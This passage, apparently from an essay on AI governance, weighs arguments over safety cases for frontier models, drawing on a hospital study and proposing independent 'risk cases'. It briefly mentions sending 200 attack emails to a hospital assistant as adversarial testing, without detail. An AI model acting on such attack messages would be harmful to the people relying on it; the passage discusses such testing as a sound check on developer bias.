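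Feakins and colleagues reply that this describes safety cases done badly, because a proper one requires the developer to collect evidence about risks from the start. They compare a frontier model to an aircraft engine, which is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not merely because it passed its tests. A developer that starts its safety case only at release also has fewer options. For example, it can no longer remove dangerous biology from the training data, and can only add safeguards to a model that has already learned it.

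This is a strong argument for starting early, but it only partly answers Greenblatt. DCB0129 and DCB0160 already require a safety case to last as long as the system, yet hospitals still copied hazard logs from other documents at the last minute. The comparison with aircraft is also limited, because an engineer can usually explain how a design decision makes an engine safer, whereas AI developers often can't predict how a training decision will affect behaviour. At least for now, AI developers will have to rely more on tests than engine makers do.

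The hospital study offers some evidence against Greenblatt's view. One team told its board that the safety case showed the team's processes were unsafe. Another team listed 99 ways care could fail and said that only a radical redesign would help. So people can write a safety case that reaches an unfavourable conclusion. But these teams didn't need a favourable one to keep their services open, and some hoped that bad news would bring them more money. An AI developer that needs a safety case to release a product has an incentive to conclude that the product is safe.

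A developer could reduce that bias by not deciding the conclusion in advance. In its Risk Reports, for example, Anthropic estimates how large the risk is, and it has raised its estimate. A developer could also ask a separate team to write a risk case, which is an argument that the model is dangerous. *Safety Cases* (2024) recommends reviewing the risk case and the safety case together. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. But even if risk cases are a poor replacement for safety cases, they might still be a useful check on them. In the hospital example, a team trying to prove that the assistant was dangerous would have had a good reason to send the 200 attack emails.
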